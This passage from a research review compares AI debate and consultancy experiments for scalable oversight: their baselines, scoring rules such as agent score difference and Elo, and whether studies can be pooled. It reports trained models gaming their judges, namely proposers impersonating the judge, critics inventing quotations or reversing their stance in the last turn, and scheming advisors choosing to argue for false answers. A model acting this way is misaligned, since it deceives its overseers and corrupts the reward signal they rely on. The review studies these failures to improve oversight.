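*CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps even less of the original idea. It collects mathematics questions that small models got wrong, has a different model, GPT-4o-mini, write a critique of each mistake, and puts a few of these examples into a larger model's prompt. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, this scored 59.2 per cent on average over five tests, against 59.0 for asking the model five times and taking the most common answer. The method saves computing power, but the small models only supply mistakes and do not supervise the larger model.

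## Do the baseline and the score decide which protocol wins?

Measured against Goel and colleagues' higher ceiling, the share of the gap that weak-to-strong students recovered fell from 0.46 to 0.33, although the students' answers stayed the same. Debate results also depend on the baseline. Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared debate with several alternatives, and debate won, tied or lost depending on the alternative.

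| Baseline | What a win over it would show | How debate did |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | Two opposed cases help more than one advisor who is wrong half the time | Won |
| Judge alone | The debate told the judge something it lacked | Won for three of four judges with the article hidden, mixed results when everyone saw the same text |
| Judge who can read the article | Nobody lost evidence by passing it through the debaters | Lost |
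| Open consultancy, all questions | The judge does better than when it hears only the case for the model's own answer | Lost with the article hidden, tied or lost elsewhere |
| Open consultancy, questions the model got wrong | The judge catches more of the model's mistakes | Won |

A win over assigned consultancy is the least informative. Sudhir and colleagues say it shows that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They think this is worth knowing, but researchers can't use it to determine which of several protocols is best.

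An unaided judge is harder to beat when everyone sees the same text than when the article is hidden, because a judge who can't see the article is nearly guessing and almost any honest quotation will help. Sudhir and colleagues see a general difficulty here: protocols give the judge different amounts of information or intelligence, and there is no obvious way to adjust for that. Double consultancy avoids much of this problem, and Arnesen, Rein and Michael's debaters beat that baseline by only two points.

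### Roger's case for letting the model choose

The open consultancy in the table differs from the one Roger proposed in *Open consultancy*. In Roger's version, an expert model picks a side and justifies it, and a less capable judge estimates the probability that the side is correct. That probability is the expert's reward in training. After training, the user adopts whichever side the expert picks on a new question, without consulting the judge.

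Roger argues that the reward makes this safe even if the expert may be scheming. Let *c*₁ be how convincing the judge finds the expert's best case for the correct side, and *c*₂ the same for the incorrect side. An expert trained to be as convincing as possible picks the side with the higher value. If *c*₁ is higher, it argues for the correct side whatever its own aims are. Assigned consultancy also beats chance when *c*₁ is higher, but the judge must work out from a single case whether the expert is lying. If the two values are equal, a scheming expert can pick the wrong side every time, while assigned consultancy is right half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew the values were equal for a question should toss a coin instead of asking an AI.

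Roger also describes conditions in which open consultancy beats debate. In one, the judge's reactions are noisy and the expert can't predict the noise. The correct case has an average convincingness of ε and the incorrect one −ε, both with standard deviation σ. The truth wins a debate only if its noisy score is higher, which has probability Φ(√2 ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a tenth of σ, that is about 56 per cent. An open consultant gets the best average reward by always arguing for the truth, so it is always right. Roger calls his assumptions somewhat unrealistic, including the assumption that presenting two cases side by side doesn't change the effect of either.

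Open consultancy also has an advantage on questions that need a long calculation. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to do the calculation in front of the judge, because half the time it will contradict that side. An open consultant can calculate first and then pick its side. Roger estimated a 0.7 chance that, after reinforcement learning, open consultancy would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY. For GPQA's science questions, with an expert that reasons before choosing, he estimated a 0.5 chance.

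Khan, the first author of the 2024 study of debates about hidden stories, disputed the starting point, objecting that how convincing an argument is depends on the protocol in which the judge hears it. A consultant can make a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who hears either alone may accept it. A judge who hears both has to choose, and decides mostly by comparing them. The truth is not guaranteed to be more convincing in consultancy, and where it is less convincing, a schemer who may choose its side will always lie.

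Roger accepted that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very capable systems, because the interaction between arguments often matters. He thought that when this would begin to matter, and for which tasks, was an empirical question.

### What if the model usually tells the truth?

A researcher who had worked on the consultancy experiments also replied to Roger, explaining why they had assigned sides evenly. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time when it chooses its own answer, a judge who always defers to it scores 90 per cent without supervising anything. The researchers wanted to measure how much useful information a judge gets from a protocol, and differences are easiest to see when the judge starts from an even chance. They thought open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the model also chose its answer.

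This problem already arises with today's models. Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90 per cent of the time on a sample of grade-school arithmetic problems, and every time when they told it the answer. A weak judge who always believed such a model would be more accurate than any real oversight procedure, so they reject accuracy as a measure.

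A coding error in the 2024 study shows how sensitive the comparison is to the baseline. After publication, Roger commented that the weaker judges would have scored higher by just trusting the consultant. Kenton and colleagues then checked their code and found that they had used the weak judge's preferred answer, instead of the consultant's, to decide which transcripts counted as open. The corrected plots of July 2024 raised open consultancy's accuracy for weak judges to roughly what the strong model achieves by answering alone. The baseline rose without any new consultations, because the re-sorted transcripts reflected what a mostly truthful model would choose.

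Roger did not think this settled much about his proposal either way. He regards open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, so it can't catch the model's own errors. He most wanted an experiment that trains a consultant to be as convincing as possible and tests whether it eventually argues for an answer it thinks is wrong because that answer is easier to defend.

The no-critic baseline in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study comes close to that experiment, though they did not present it as one. Accuracy first rose, as Roger would expect, then fell as the proposer learned other ways to be convincing. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of the proposer's solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60 per cent nearly all of them did.

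So the solution that judge found most convincing was often no longer the correct one. This suggests a second reason that an open baseline made from an untrained model's choices looks better than it should, which is that it measures how often a model is honest before it has been rewarded for winning. The result doesn't refute Roger's predictions, which concerned reading and science questions.

### Scoring the incentive

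Sudhir and colleagues respond by scoring the reward an advisor would get for telling the truth against the reward it would get for lying. For one question, the experimenter runs the protocol with the advisor arguing for the true answer and notes the probability *a* that the judge gives that answer. Then the advisor argues for the false answer, and the experimenter notes the probability *b* that the judge gives the false one. The agent score difference (ASD) is

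ASD = log *a* − log *b*

with natural logarithms. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. A judge who believes everything has *a* = *b* = 1 and an ASD of zero, however honest the advisor happens to be.

Take two judges. Judge A is trusting. It gives an honest advisor's answer a probability of 0.8, and a lying advisor's answer 0.6. Judge B is more guarded and gives them 0.65 and 0.35. When the advisor lies, the probability left for the truth is 1 − *b*, or 0.4 for A and 0.65 for B. If the advisor is honest in a share *h* of cases, the judge's mean probability on the truth is

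*ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *b*)

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to an honest advisor's answer (*a*) | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Probability given to a lying advisor's answer (*b*) | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Mean probability on the truth, sides assigned evenly | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Mean probability on the truth, advisor honest 90% of the time | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| ASD | 0.29 | 0.62 |

B is the better judge when sides are assigned evenly, and A is better when the advisor is mostly honest. The ranking flips at *h* = 0.625. A's advantage in the open condition comes entirely from trusting an advisor who is usually honest. An experimenter who reported only the open result would choose A, even though a dishonest advisor has more to gain with A than with B.

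Sudhir and colleagues also model how an advisor might respond to these incentives, supposing that it tells the truth with probability e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β)), where β measures how loosely its behaviour follows the reward. With β = 1, an advisor tells the truth 57 per cent of the time when facing A and 65 per cent when facing B. The mean probability assigned to the truth is then 0.63 for A and 0.65 for B, so B is ahead again.

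But if β is close to zero, the advisor almost always argues for the side with the higher reward. Under both judges that is the true side, so both advisors become honest, and A's mean rises to 0.80 while B's stays at 0.65. This is Roger's argument in different notation. For an advisor that maximizes reward perfectly, the only thing that matters is whether *a* is greater than *b*, but the size of the difference matters to the extent that training is noisy or incomplete.

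### Were the earlier comparisons incorrect?

Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the baseline comparison in earlier debate experiments was incorrect. Their reason is that judge accuracy is equivalent to ASD for debates in which both sides write at the same time, but not for consultancy. The algebra supports a weaker conclusion. With sides assigned evenly, *h* is one half, and the judge's mean probability on the truth is

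½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2

The mean therefore depends only on the difference between the scores an honest advisor and a lying one can obtain. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and rises by half a point for every point by which the honest advisor's score is higher. The identity also holds for plain accuracy if *a* and *b* are the shares of honest and lying advisors whom the judge believes.

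In Michael and colleagues' GPT-4 consultancies, judges believed 74 per cent of the honest consultants and 13 per cent of the lying ones, so *a* is 0.74 and *b* is 0.13. The formula then gives an accuracy of 80.5 per cent, close to the reported 80. Their judges' accuracies of 78 per cent in debate and 80 per cent in consultancy therefore also measure how much more often judges believed honest speakers than lying ones, and researchers can compare them on that basis.

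The log version can still disagree with the mean, but the disagreement isn't always to its credit. Imagine a judge who gives an honest advisor's answer a probability of 0.02 and a lying advisor's 0.01. Its ASD is 0.69, better than B's, although it barely tells the two apart and believes nobody. To avoid infinite values, Sudhir and colleagues recommend a version built on Brier scores, and they use it for all their results. As they print it, that version is

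ASD = −[(*a* − 1)² + *b*²] + [*a*² + (*b* − 1)²]

The squares cancel, leaving 2(*a* − *b*). This is four times the amount by which the even-assignment mean exceeds one half, so the two scores always rank protocols in the same order.

The claim holds only as a warning about open designs, where the mean depends on *h* and therefore on the tendencies of the models used. Using even assignment avoids this problem but makes consultancy a weak baseline. A weak baseline limits what a win proves, which is a separate problem from measurement error.

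Both scores are also averages, which can hide questions on which a protocol rewards lying. Suppose that under one protocol *a* − *b* is 0.5 on 80 questions and −0.5 on another 20, for an average of 0.3, while under a second protocol it is 0.1 on all 100. The first protocol's average is three times as high, but an advisor that fully learned its incentives would lie on 20 questions under it and on none under the second. Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at a protocol's worst scores in future work, because a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past a reviewer could be enough for a catastrophe.

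### A hundred arithmetic questions

They tested the measure on 100 problems from GSM8K, with wrong answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to look plausible. The judge was always GPT-4o-mini. The advisors were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. Besides debate and consultancy, they tested a simplified stand-in for RLHF that they call propaganda, in which the judge reads one argument for one answer and cannot reply.

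The last column converts their scores back into the judge's mean probability on the truth, assuming that their program computes the formula as printed.

| Protocol | ASD (Brier version) | Equivalent mean probability on the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.235 | 0.81 |
| One argument, no conversation | 1.229 | 0.81 |
| Assigned consultancy, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 | 0.57 to 0.59 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 | 0.84 to 0.86 |

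The unaided judge has no advisor, so to give it an ASD, Sudhir and colleagues imagine rewarding a model for agreeing with what the judge already thought, as in ordinary supervised learning. On this account, the judge alone is a legitimate baseline even when it lacks the text, because the question is how well its opinions would serve as a reward.

Debate ranked first, but it beat the unaided judge by only three to five points of probability, on 100 questions with one judge, and the published summary gives no margins of error. The number of turns made no significant difference. The researchers call the experiment demonstrative and call for more questions, more judges and harder tasks.

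Consultancy's poor showing is the more striking result. Judges who could question the advisor did far worse than judges who read a single argument or none. The researchers infer that conversation makes the judge easier to manipulate. They may be right, but the consultants also had different instructions. The prompt for debaters and single-argument advisors asked for the best possible case. The consultants' prompt added that convincing the judge was their sole goal and that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct. Testing the effect of conversation would require keeping the instructions the same.

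The researchers also tested whether stronger advisors increased the advantage of arguing for the truth, as Khan and colleagues had found using debaters' ratings. For each protocol, they fitted a line relating ASD to an advisor's expected reward. The slope was positive in all four versions of debate. In the four versions of consultancy it ranged from −7.2 to +6.8, as one would expect from lines fitted to five advisors when there is no stable relationship.

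### Where to put the floor

The baseline also affects the score in a training study, because researchers often report the performance gap recovered and must choose the floor of that gap. Kenton and colleagues (2026) report that debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap. Their floor is the peak accuracy of the same training without a critic, 72.63 per cent. Debate peaked at 74.74 per cent and training on the answer key at 77.30 per cent, so the share recovered is 2.11/4.67, or 0.45.

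Weak-to-strong studies use the supervisor's own score as the baseline. The judge in this experiment solved 66.70 per cent of the same held-out problems. Relative to that baseline, debate recovered 8.04 of a possible 10.60 percentage points, or about 76 per cent.

| Floor | Training without a critic | Training with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Training without a critic (72.63%) | 0% | 45% |
| The judge's own accuracy (66.70%) | 56% | 76% |

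The 45 per cent is an estimate of how much the critic added, as a share of what it could have added. The 76 per cent measures how far the model got beyond its supervisor, and the model also covered most of that distance with no opponent. It would therefore be misleading to credit debate with the 76 per cent, or to compare the 45 per cent with a weak-to-strong result. Even the 76 per cent is not fully comparable with those results, because a weak-to-strong teacher is first trained on the task and this judge was not.

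The smaller denominator also makes the 45 per cent more sensitive to error. The researchers trained on the answer key only once, and the lower end of their interval for that peak is 75.85. If the true peak were 75.85, the two shares would be 66 and 88 per cent. Both shares describe only the peak of each training run, so neither measures the stability afterwards, which Kenton and colleagues consider more important.

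### Ratings for judges and debaters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, use no baseline protocol and score oversight as a contest between two parties. In their debate game, the debaters try to defeat oversight and the judge tries to reach the right verdict. Every model plays both parts and receives a separate Elo rating for each, fitted to its record of wins, as in chess. If the judge's rating is *J* and the debaters' is *D*, the judge's chance of winning is

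1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *J*)/400))

Equal ratings give each side an even chance of winning, and a judge 400 points behind should win about one game in eleven. The researchers then plot these ratings against each model's general Elo on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies.

On TruthfulQA, judges' ratings rose with their general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and PrOntoQA, and on BoolQ neither rating moved much. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests a competent judge might remain effective against very persuasive debaters.

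The flat line has a simpler cause, which they partly acknowledge when they call it an expected result of debate's adversarial nature. The same model argues both sides, so if it becomes more persuasive, its arguments for the truth and for the lie both become more convincing. An Elo rating suits a game in which one party's skill hurts the other, but here one of the two debaters is helping the judge. Unlike ASD, the rating doesn't separate what a debater can achieve by honesty from what it can achieve by lying, so it can't show whether a stronger debater would benefit more from honesty or from lying.

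The rising line is also hard to interpret without the judge's unaided score. A more capable judge model can answer more TruthfulQA questions correctly on its own, so it would score higher even if it ignored the debate. Only 20 questions came from each question set.

Engels and colleagues estimate from their fitted lines that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time when the overseen system is 400 general Elo points ahead and the number of intermediate overseers is chosen to give the best odds. They point out that a judge who picks a side at random succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The estimate extends the lines well beyond the data, because the models in the study spanned only 274 points.

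## Can the results be added together?

Results can be added together only when the studies asked the same question and measured the answer in the same way. An Elo rating, a macro-F1 and a share of a performance gap, for example, cannot be averaged. The table below sorts eleven of the main experiments, each the principal one in its study, by the seven design choices. "Qwen study" refers to the 2026 work that trained Qwen3-30B to debate competition mathematics.

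| Study | Task | Judge | Judge's weakness | Sides | Optimisation | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Stories (QuALITY) | People | Hidden text | Assigned | None | Assigned consultancy | Judge accuracy |
| Khan and colleagues | Stories (QuALITY) | People, models | Hidden text | Assigned | Best-of-16 | Assigned consultancy, judge alone | Judge accuracy |
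| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | QuALITY and eight other sets | Models | Hidden text or less skill | Assigned | Best-of-4 | Assigned and open consultancy, judge alone | Judge accuracy |
| Arnesen, Rein and Michael | Stories (QuALITY) | Model | Hidden text | Assigned | Training | Assigned and double consultancy | Judge accuracy |
| Carro and colleagues | Statements about little-known science | People, models | Less knowledge | Assigned | None | Assigned consultancy, judge's earlier opinion | Judge accuracy |
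| Elasky and colleagues | Code, grid puzzles | Models | Less skill | Proposer and critic both free | None | Proposer without a critic | Macro-F1 |
| Arcadia Alignment | Code, grid puzzles, formal proofs | Model | Less skill | Proposer free, critic opposes | Best-of-N | Proposer without a critic | Proposer accuracy |
| Qwen study | Competition mathematics | Model | Less skill | Proposer free, critic opposes | Training | Proposer without a critic | Proposer accuracy |
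| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Competition mathematics | Model | Less skill | Proposer free, critic opposes | Training | Proposer without a critic | Proposer accuracy |
| Bowman and colleagues | Exams, timed stories | People | Less time or knowledge | No sides | None | Person alone, model alone | Accuracy of the pair |
| Burns and colleagues | Language benchmarks, chess, preferences | Small model | Less skill | No sides | Training on weak labels | Teacher, ceiling | Performance gap recovered |

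The next table counts how many of the seven choices differ between each pair of debate studies. The count is lenient, since two studies differ on a choice only if they have no option in common. Studies that share even one set of questions count as having the same task, and a judge who lacks knowledge counts the same as one who lacks skill. The table leaves out the sandwiching and weak-to-strong studies because nobody in them argues for a side.

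| | Michael | Khan | Kenton 2024 | Arnesen | Carro | Elasky | Arcadia | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | 1 | | | | | | | |
| Kenton 2024 | 2 | 0 | | | | | | |
| Arnesen | 2 | 1 | 1 | | | | | |
| Carro | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | | | | |
| Elasky | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | | | |
| Arcadia | 7 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | | |
| Qwen | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | |
| Kenton 2026 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

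On average, two debate studies differ on nearly four of the seven design choices. Most fall into one of two groups. Five assign the debaters' sides and measure how often the judge is right, and any two of these differ on at most three choices. Three let a proposer write its own answer and measure how good that answer becomes, and any two of these differ on at most two. Studies from different groups differ on three to seven choices. Elasky and colleagues' experiment fits neither group because it lets the proposer write its own answer but measures the judge's performance.

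Two results with a low count can't always be combined, and the pair with the lowest count in each of the two groups shows why.

### The same prompts on nine tasks

By this count, Kenton and colleagues (2024) match Khan and colleagues on all seven choices. They based their procedure and prompts on the earlier study's wherever they could and included QuALITY among their nine tasks. Their study is the closest thing to a replication in this literature.

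Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters lead the judge to the truth. Kenton and colleagues later found a weaker version of this effect. In their study, the advantage of arguing for the truth seemed to grow slightly with the debaters' ratings on the tasks with a hidden article, but there was hardly any trend on the others. They concluded that the original finding may not generalise well beyond QuALITY.

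That is a reasonable reading, but the studies differed in more than their tasks. Khan and colleagues rated 20 debaters over three-round debates, while Kenton and colleagues rated five on opening arguments alone. Khan's team built its debaters mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic models, and Kenton's mostly from Google models. For best-of-N sampling, Khan's team had a model score each draft against a placeholder argument, using the probabilities it gave to each verdict. Kenton's team could not get those probabilities from its debater, so it asked the debater to pick the most persuasive of four drafts. This selection raised the debaters' ratings without significantly raising the judge's accuracy.

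Even the shared questions differed slightly. Both teams cut QuALITY's four answer options to two. Khan and colleagues kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and used only questions from the harder part of the set. Kenton and colleagues generally kept the correct answer and a random wrong one. A random wrong answer is often easier to reject, which leaves a persuasive debater less room to influence the judge.

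The direction of the effect stayed the same when the models, tasks and sampling changed, which is some evidence for it. But the size of the effect in one study can't be applied to the other. To learn how much of the weakening came from the tasks, somebody would have to run the 20 original debaters on the nine tasks, or the five later ones on the original questions.

### Two attempts at mathematics

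By the same count, the Qwen study and Kenton and colleagues (2026) differ in one choice, the set of mathematics problems. Debate improved the proposer in both, but it led to judge hacking in the Qwen study and limited judge hacking in the other.

The two experiments differ in more ways than their shared outline suggests.

| | Qwen study | Kenton and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Room to improve | Model had nearly mastered the problems | Model began slightly below the judge's 66.7 per cent |
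| Reasoning | At most 768 tokens a turn, a little under 600 words | No comparable restriction |
| Debater | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Length of a critique | Up to the same 768 tokens | 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for more |
| Fine-tuning | Part of the model's parameters | All of them |
| Measure of hacking | Agreement with the answer key | Matthews correlation coefficient |
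| Runs | One of each version | Four with a critic, three without |

The teams also explain the trouble differently. The Qwen team blames the rules. Its critic was rewarded only for persuading the judge that the proposal was wrong, and it spoke last. In the longer of the team's two debate formats, the critic learned to call the proposal correct in its first turn and then condemn it in its final one, when the proposer could no longer reply. The team expected these rules to lead to similar behavior with other models and tasks. Kenton and colleagues instead think the problems were too easy for the Qwen model. That could matter because when almost all the solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to report and can usually win only by inventing some.

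Kenton and colleagues' results are some evidence against the first explanation as it stands. Their basic format also gave the critic the last word and no reward for honesty, and the judge still did well, but only with the word limits. In their early runs without limits, the critic won nearly every debate, much as in the Qwen study, so a strong judge was not enough by itself.

The judge's strength probably matters as well, since both teams varied it and found that a weaker judge did worse. When the Qwen team used a judge as strong as its debaters, the judge still came to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly. When Kenton and colleagues stopped their judge from reasoning at length, its verdicts became less reliable, and the critic began inventing quotations from the solution.

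Kenton and colleagues think the results differ because of how difficult the problems were for the model, but neither team varied that difficulty. Comparing the two experiments doesn't settle the question either, because they differ in at least eight ways, any of which could explain the different outcomes, alone or in combination. A researcher could isolate the cause by starting from one experiment and swapping in the other's features one at a time. Researchers outside Google could do this only by starting from the Qwen experiment, because Kenton and colleagues used Google's own problems and training algorithm.

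### Does another turn help?

In the original theory, extra turns matter a great deal because they let debaters narrow a dispute to something the judge can check. Four studies tested the effect of extra turns, and their results seem to contradict each other.

| Study | The extra turns | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Two more rounds from both debaters | Judge accuracy | No significant difference |
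| Elasky and colleagues | Rebuttals from proposer and critic | The judge's macro-F1 | No measurable difference |
| Arcadia Alignment | One reply from the proposer | Accuracy of the answer that selection favours | Better on code and grid puzzles, worse on formal proofs |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | One reply from the proposer | Trained proposer's accuracy and the judge's reliability | No advantage with the normal judge, better with a weakened one |

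The first two studies tested whether the judge gave better verdicts on debates between models that had not been trained to win. The other two tested whether rewarding a proposer based on such verdicts led to better answers. Elasky and colleagues point out that a turn that never changes a verdict in the first kind of experiment might still matter in the second. Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2024 that trained debaters might learn to use later rounds better.

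Most of the table would fit one pattern, in which a rebuttal helps when the judge has little chance to work out the answer by itself. A rebuttal helped Arcadia Alignment's judge, which gave its verdict in a single token with no reasoning beforehand, and Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, which had hardly more room to reason. It added nothing for the normal judge in 2026, or for Elasky and colleagues' judges, several of whom checked the argument for themselves.

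However, the judges in the 2024 study also answered without reasoning first, and extra rounds did not help them. The pattern would need a second condition, that the debaters are under real pressure to win, and the formal proofs would still not fit it. This explanation was devised after seeing the results of four studies, so it is only a guess worth testing. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and Nakasako's later summary, also casts some doubt on it. The summary links debate's benefit to a judge above some threshold of capability, while the 2026 training study found that a weaker judge gained more from additional rounds. Both may be true if the benefit is greatest for judges of middling capability, but nobody has measured it across the full range in a single experiment.

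An extra turn also changes who speaks last. Adding a reply to a critique gives the proposer the last word, and adding another critique after that returns it to the critic. In the Qwen study's longer format, the critic used the last turn for its final reversal. A study that adds one turn therefore differs from one that adds two in who speaks last as well as in length.

Elasky and colleagues "do not attempt to fully reconcile" the QuALITY results with the weaker ones that followed. They cite differences in protocol, task and judge, and say that their own test for when debate helps does not transfer cleanly to debates with assigned sides. Their restraint seems right, but it means that the field already has results its researchers cannot compare directly, after only a modest number of experiments.

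### What pooling takes

Researchers have combined results from very different experiments on people working with AI systems. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), whose main finding Recchia and colleagues cite, covers 106 experiments with many kinds of tasks.

Each experiment had to report how well people did alone, how well the system did alone and how well the two did together. This let Vaccaro and colleagues turn every comparison into the same unit, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. They found that, on average, combinations scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone.

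They also recorded features of each experiment, such as the type of task and which partner was better alone, and tested whether the effect varied with them. These results were more useful than the average. Combinations showed losses in tasks that called for a decision and gains in tasks that called for creating something. The average was also unstable. When the analysis included only experiments from 2022 and 2023, there was no overall loss or gain.

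A small part of the debate literature meets the first requirement. Four studies had people judge both debates and assigned consultancies, and one of them did so twice, first with human advisors and then with GPT-4. The last column gives the odds ratio, a common unit for combining percentages. The odds of a right verdict are the number of right verdicts divided by the number of wrong ones, and the ratio compares the odds after debate with the odds after consultancy.

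| Study | Right after consultancy (%) | Right after debate (%) | Gain (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisors | 74 | 84 | +10 | 1.8 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 80 | 78 | −2 | 0.9 |
| Khan and colleagues | 78 | 88 | +10 | 2.1 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 60.0 | 70.1 | +10.1 | 1.6 |
| Carro and colleagues | 48.8 | 57.6 | +8.8 | 1.4 |

Four of the five gains are very similar in percentage points, and an average weighted by the number of sessions is about nine. But how the gains compare depends on the unit. Although Khan and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues both found a ten-point gain, Khan and colleagues' is clearly larger in odds, because going from 78% to 88% removes nearly half of the remaining errors and going from 60% to 70% removes a quarter.

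The nine-point figure is also affected by flaws in the underlying studies, including the order of Rahman and colleagues' sessions and the way Carro and colleagues assigned people to protocols. More importantly, it compares debate with an advisor who is wrong half the time. It doesn't show whether debate beats an unaided judge or an honest advisor, because the studies share no comparison with either.

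The second requirement can't be met. Even if each of the seven choices had only two options, there would be 128 possible designs, and researchers have tried about a dozen. Most studies with hidden text also had assigned sides, and vice versa, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

Meta-analysis also treats its studies as independent evidence, but these studies are only partly independent. The QuALITY studies draw on the same collection of stories. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained their judge on the human verdicts from two of the other studies in the table. Kenton and colleagues (2024) reused prompts, and Elasky and colleagues built their software on Arnesen's code. A fault in a shared prompt or story will appear in several results and look like agreement.

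### Fifteen answers to the same question

Differences in design would matter less if design had only a small effect on results. *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests* (Landy, Jia and colleagues, 2020) measured the size of that effect in psychology. Up to 15 research teams independently designed materials to test the same five hypotheses, on subjects such as moral judgement and negotiation. More than 15,000 participants were then randomly assigned to the different versions.

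For four of the five hypotheses, some teams' materials produced a statistically significant effect in one direction and other teams' materials produced a significant effect in the other. Even the narrowest range of estimates for any hypothesis ran from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations. The teams' skill explained almost none of the variation between their results.

These were mostly subtle effects on people's attitudes, and a procedure that shows a judge the decisive line of a story may be less sensitive to wording. But wording can matter in oversight experiments too. Elasky and colleagues' largest gain on code fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when they changed only the judge's prompt, by simplifying it. Landy and colleagues also drew every team's participants from the same pool, whereas two debate studies usually differ in their judges and models as well as their materials. A ten-point gap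 between two debate studies could therefore arise even if debate worked equally well in both.

### Should everyone run the same experiment?

A shared protocol would make results easier to compare. If the two mathematics teams had used the same problems and the same limits on critiques, their disagreement about judge hacking would have been evidence about the models. Shared questions already help on a small scale. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses debate to help a weak model extract trustworthy information from a strong one before labeling examples, and tests this on the language benchmarks from OpenAI's original weak-to-strong experiments. It reports better results with this help. Readers can compare its results with OpenAI's on the same questions, provided that the models match too.

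However, agreement between unlike experiments is often better evidence than agreement between similar ones. In the studies by Carro and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues, debate kept people from abandoning right answers, although the two teams worked independently with different materials. If both had followed the same script, the agreement might have come from the script. Landy and colleagues' results also show the risk of standardizing. If the field had adopted one team's materials as the standard, later researchers would have measured their effect more and more precisely, but could not have learned from their data that another team's materials reversed it.

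Relying on QuALITY was nearly a mistake of this kind. It was the main testing ground for debate from 2022 to 2024. Kenton and colleagues objected that hiding a text from the judge limits how far an experiment can test the advantages that theory predicts, since future systems will also differ from people in reasoning and knowledge. By then, Khan and colleagues had made the field's most hopeful finding the title of their paper, "Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers", which is in the present tense and doesn't mention stories. One commenter asked them to change it to say that persuasive debaters had led to truthful answers in their experiments. A second team using QuALITY would probably have found the same trend.

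A shared set of questions can also contain errors. While running debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Elasky and colleagues found problems whose tests did not match their written specifications, and they compiled a corrected version. If every team scored its judges against the uncorrected tests, they would all penalise the same correct verdicts, and comparing their results would not reveal the mistake. Question sets also become too easy as models improve. When the same researchers looked for tasks that were still difficult for their models, they found that most were either close to solved or badly labelled.

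These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because studies can share part of a protocol. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues kept most of Khan and colleagues' procedure but changed the tasks, which let them see that the trend was weaker. If they had changed nothing, they would have learned only about QuALITY, and if they had started afresh, they could not have made that comparison. Few studies have followed their example. The 2026 studies mostly chose new tasks, rules and scores together, so we can learn a good deal from each about its own setting but very little about why its results differ from those of other studies.

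## What would a standard experiment need?

Studies that use different tasks, models and rules can still be compared if they measure the same few things. A workable standard would therefore let researchers vary the experiment, and would mostly prescribe which comparisons they run and what they publish. Nearly everything it needs already exists in some study, but none of the studies described so far has all of it.

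### Six conditions and a measured gap

The choice of baseline can decide whether debate appears to help, so a standard should fix a set of comparisons. Elasky and colleagues come closest with what they call a ladder, in which the judge gets a little more help at each step. The table adds a condition with two separate advisors, which they tried on only two pairs of models.

| Condition | What the judge gets | What comparing it with full debate reveals |
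|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The question | Whether the judge needed help at all |
| Bare answer | The stronger model's answer | Whether arguments add anything to the answer |
| Single advisor | The answer and the model's defence of it | Whether an opponent adds anything |
| Two separate advisors | Two cases made independently | Whether a second voice is enough without an exchange |
| One objection | The answer and a critic's opening statement | Whether replies add anything |
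| Full debate | Everything, including replies | – |

When the debaters have a text that the judge lacks, the experiment also needs a judge who can read it, to show how much evidence the debaters fail to pass on. Elasky and colleagues kept the proposer's answer the same in every condition. Otherwise, one condition could look better only because the model happened to write better answers for it.

Giving every judge the same instructions would affect some judges differently from others. The simpler prompt that raised the Qwen judge's consultancy score by eight points lowered the gpt-oss judge's score by two to seven points in all four conditions that Elasky and colleagues reran. Part of that drop came from formatting, since the share of debate verdicts that their software could read fell from over 99 per cent to 87. Running every judge with at least two prompts is safer, because bad instructions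 can lower the baseline score and create an apparent gain from debate.

A study should also test how well each party, working alone, answers the same questions and judges someone else's answers. Carro and colleagues chose a debater that outranked their model judges on public leaderboards. They did not report its accuracy on their questions, reasoning that defending a false statement takes other skills, such as persuasion. That is a good reason to measure persuasion too, but without the debater's accuracy we can't tell whether Claude Sonnet 4 failed to gain from debate because it already knew nearly as much as the debater.

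### Two kinds of error

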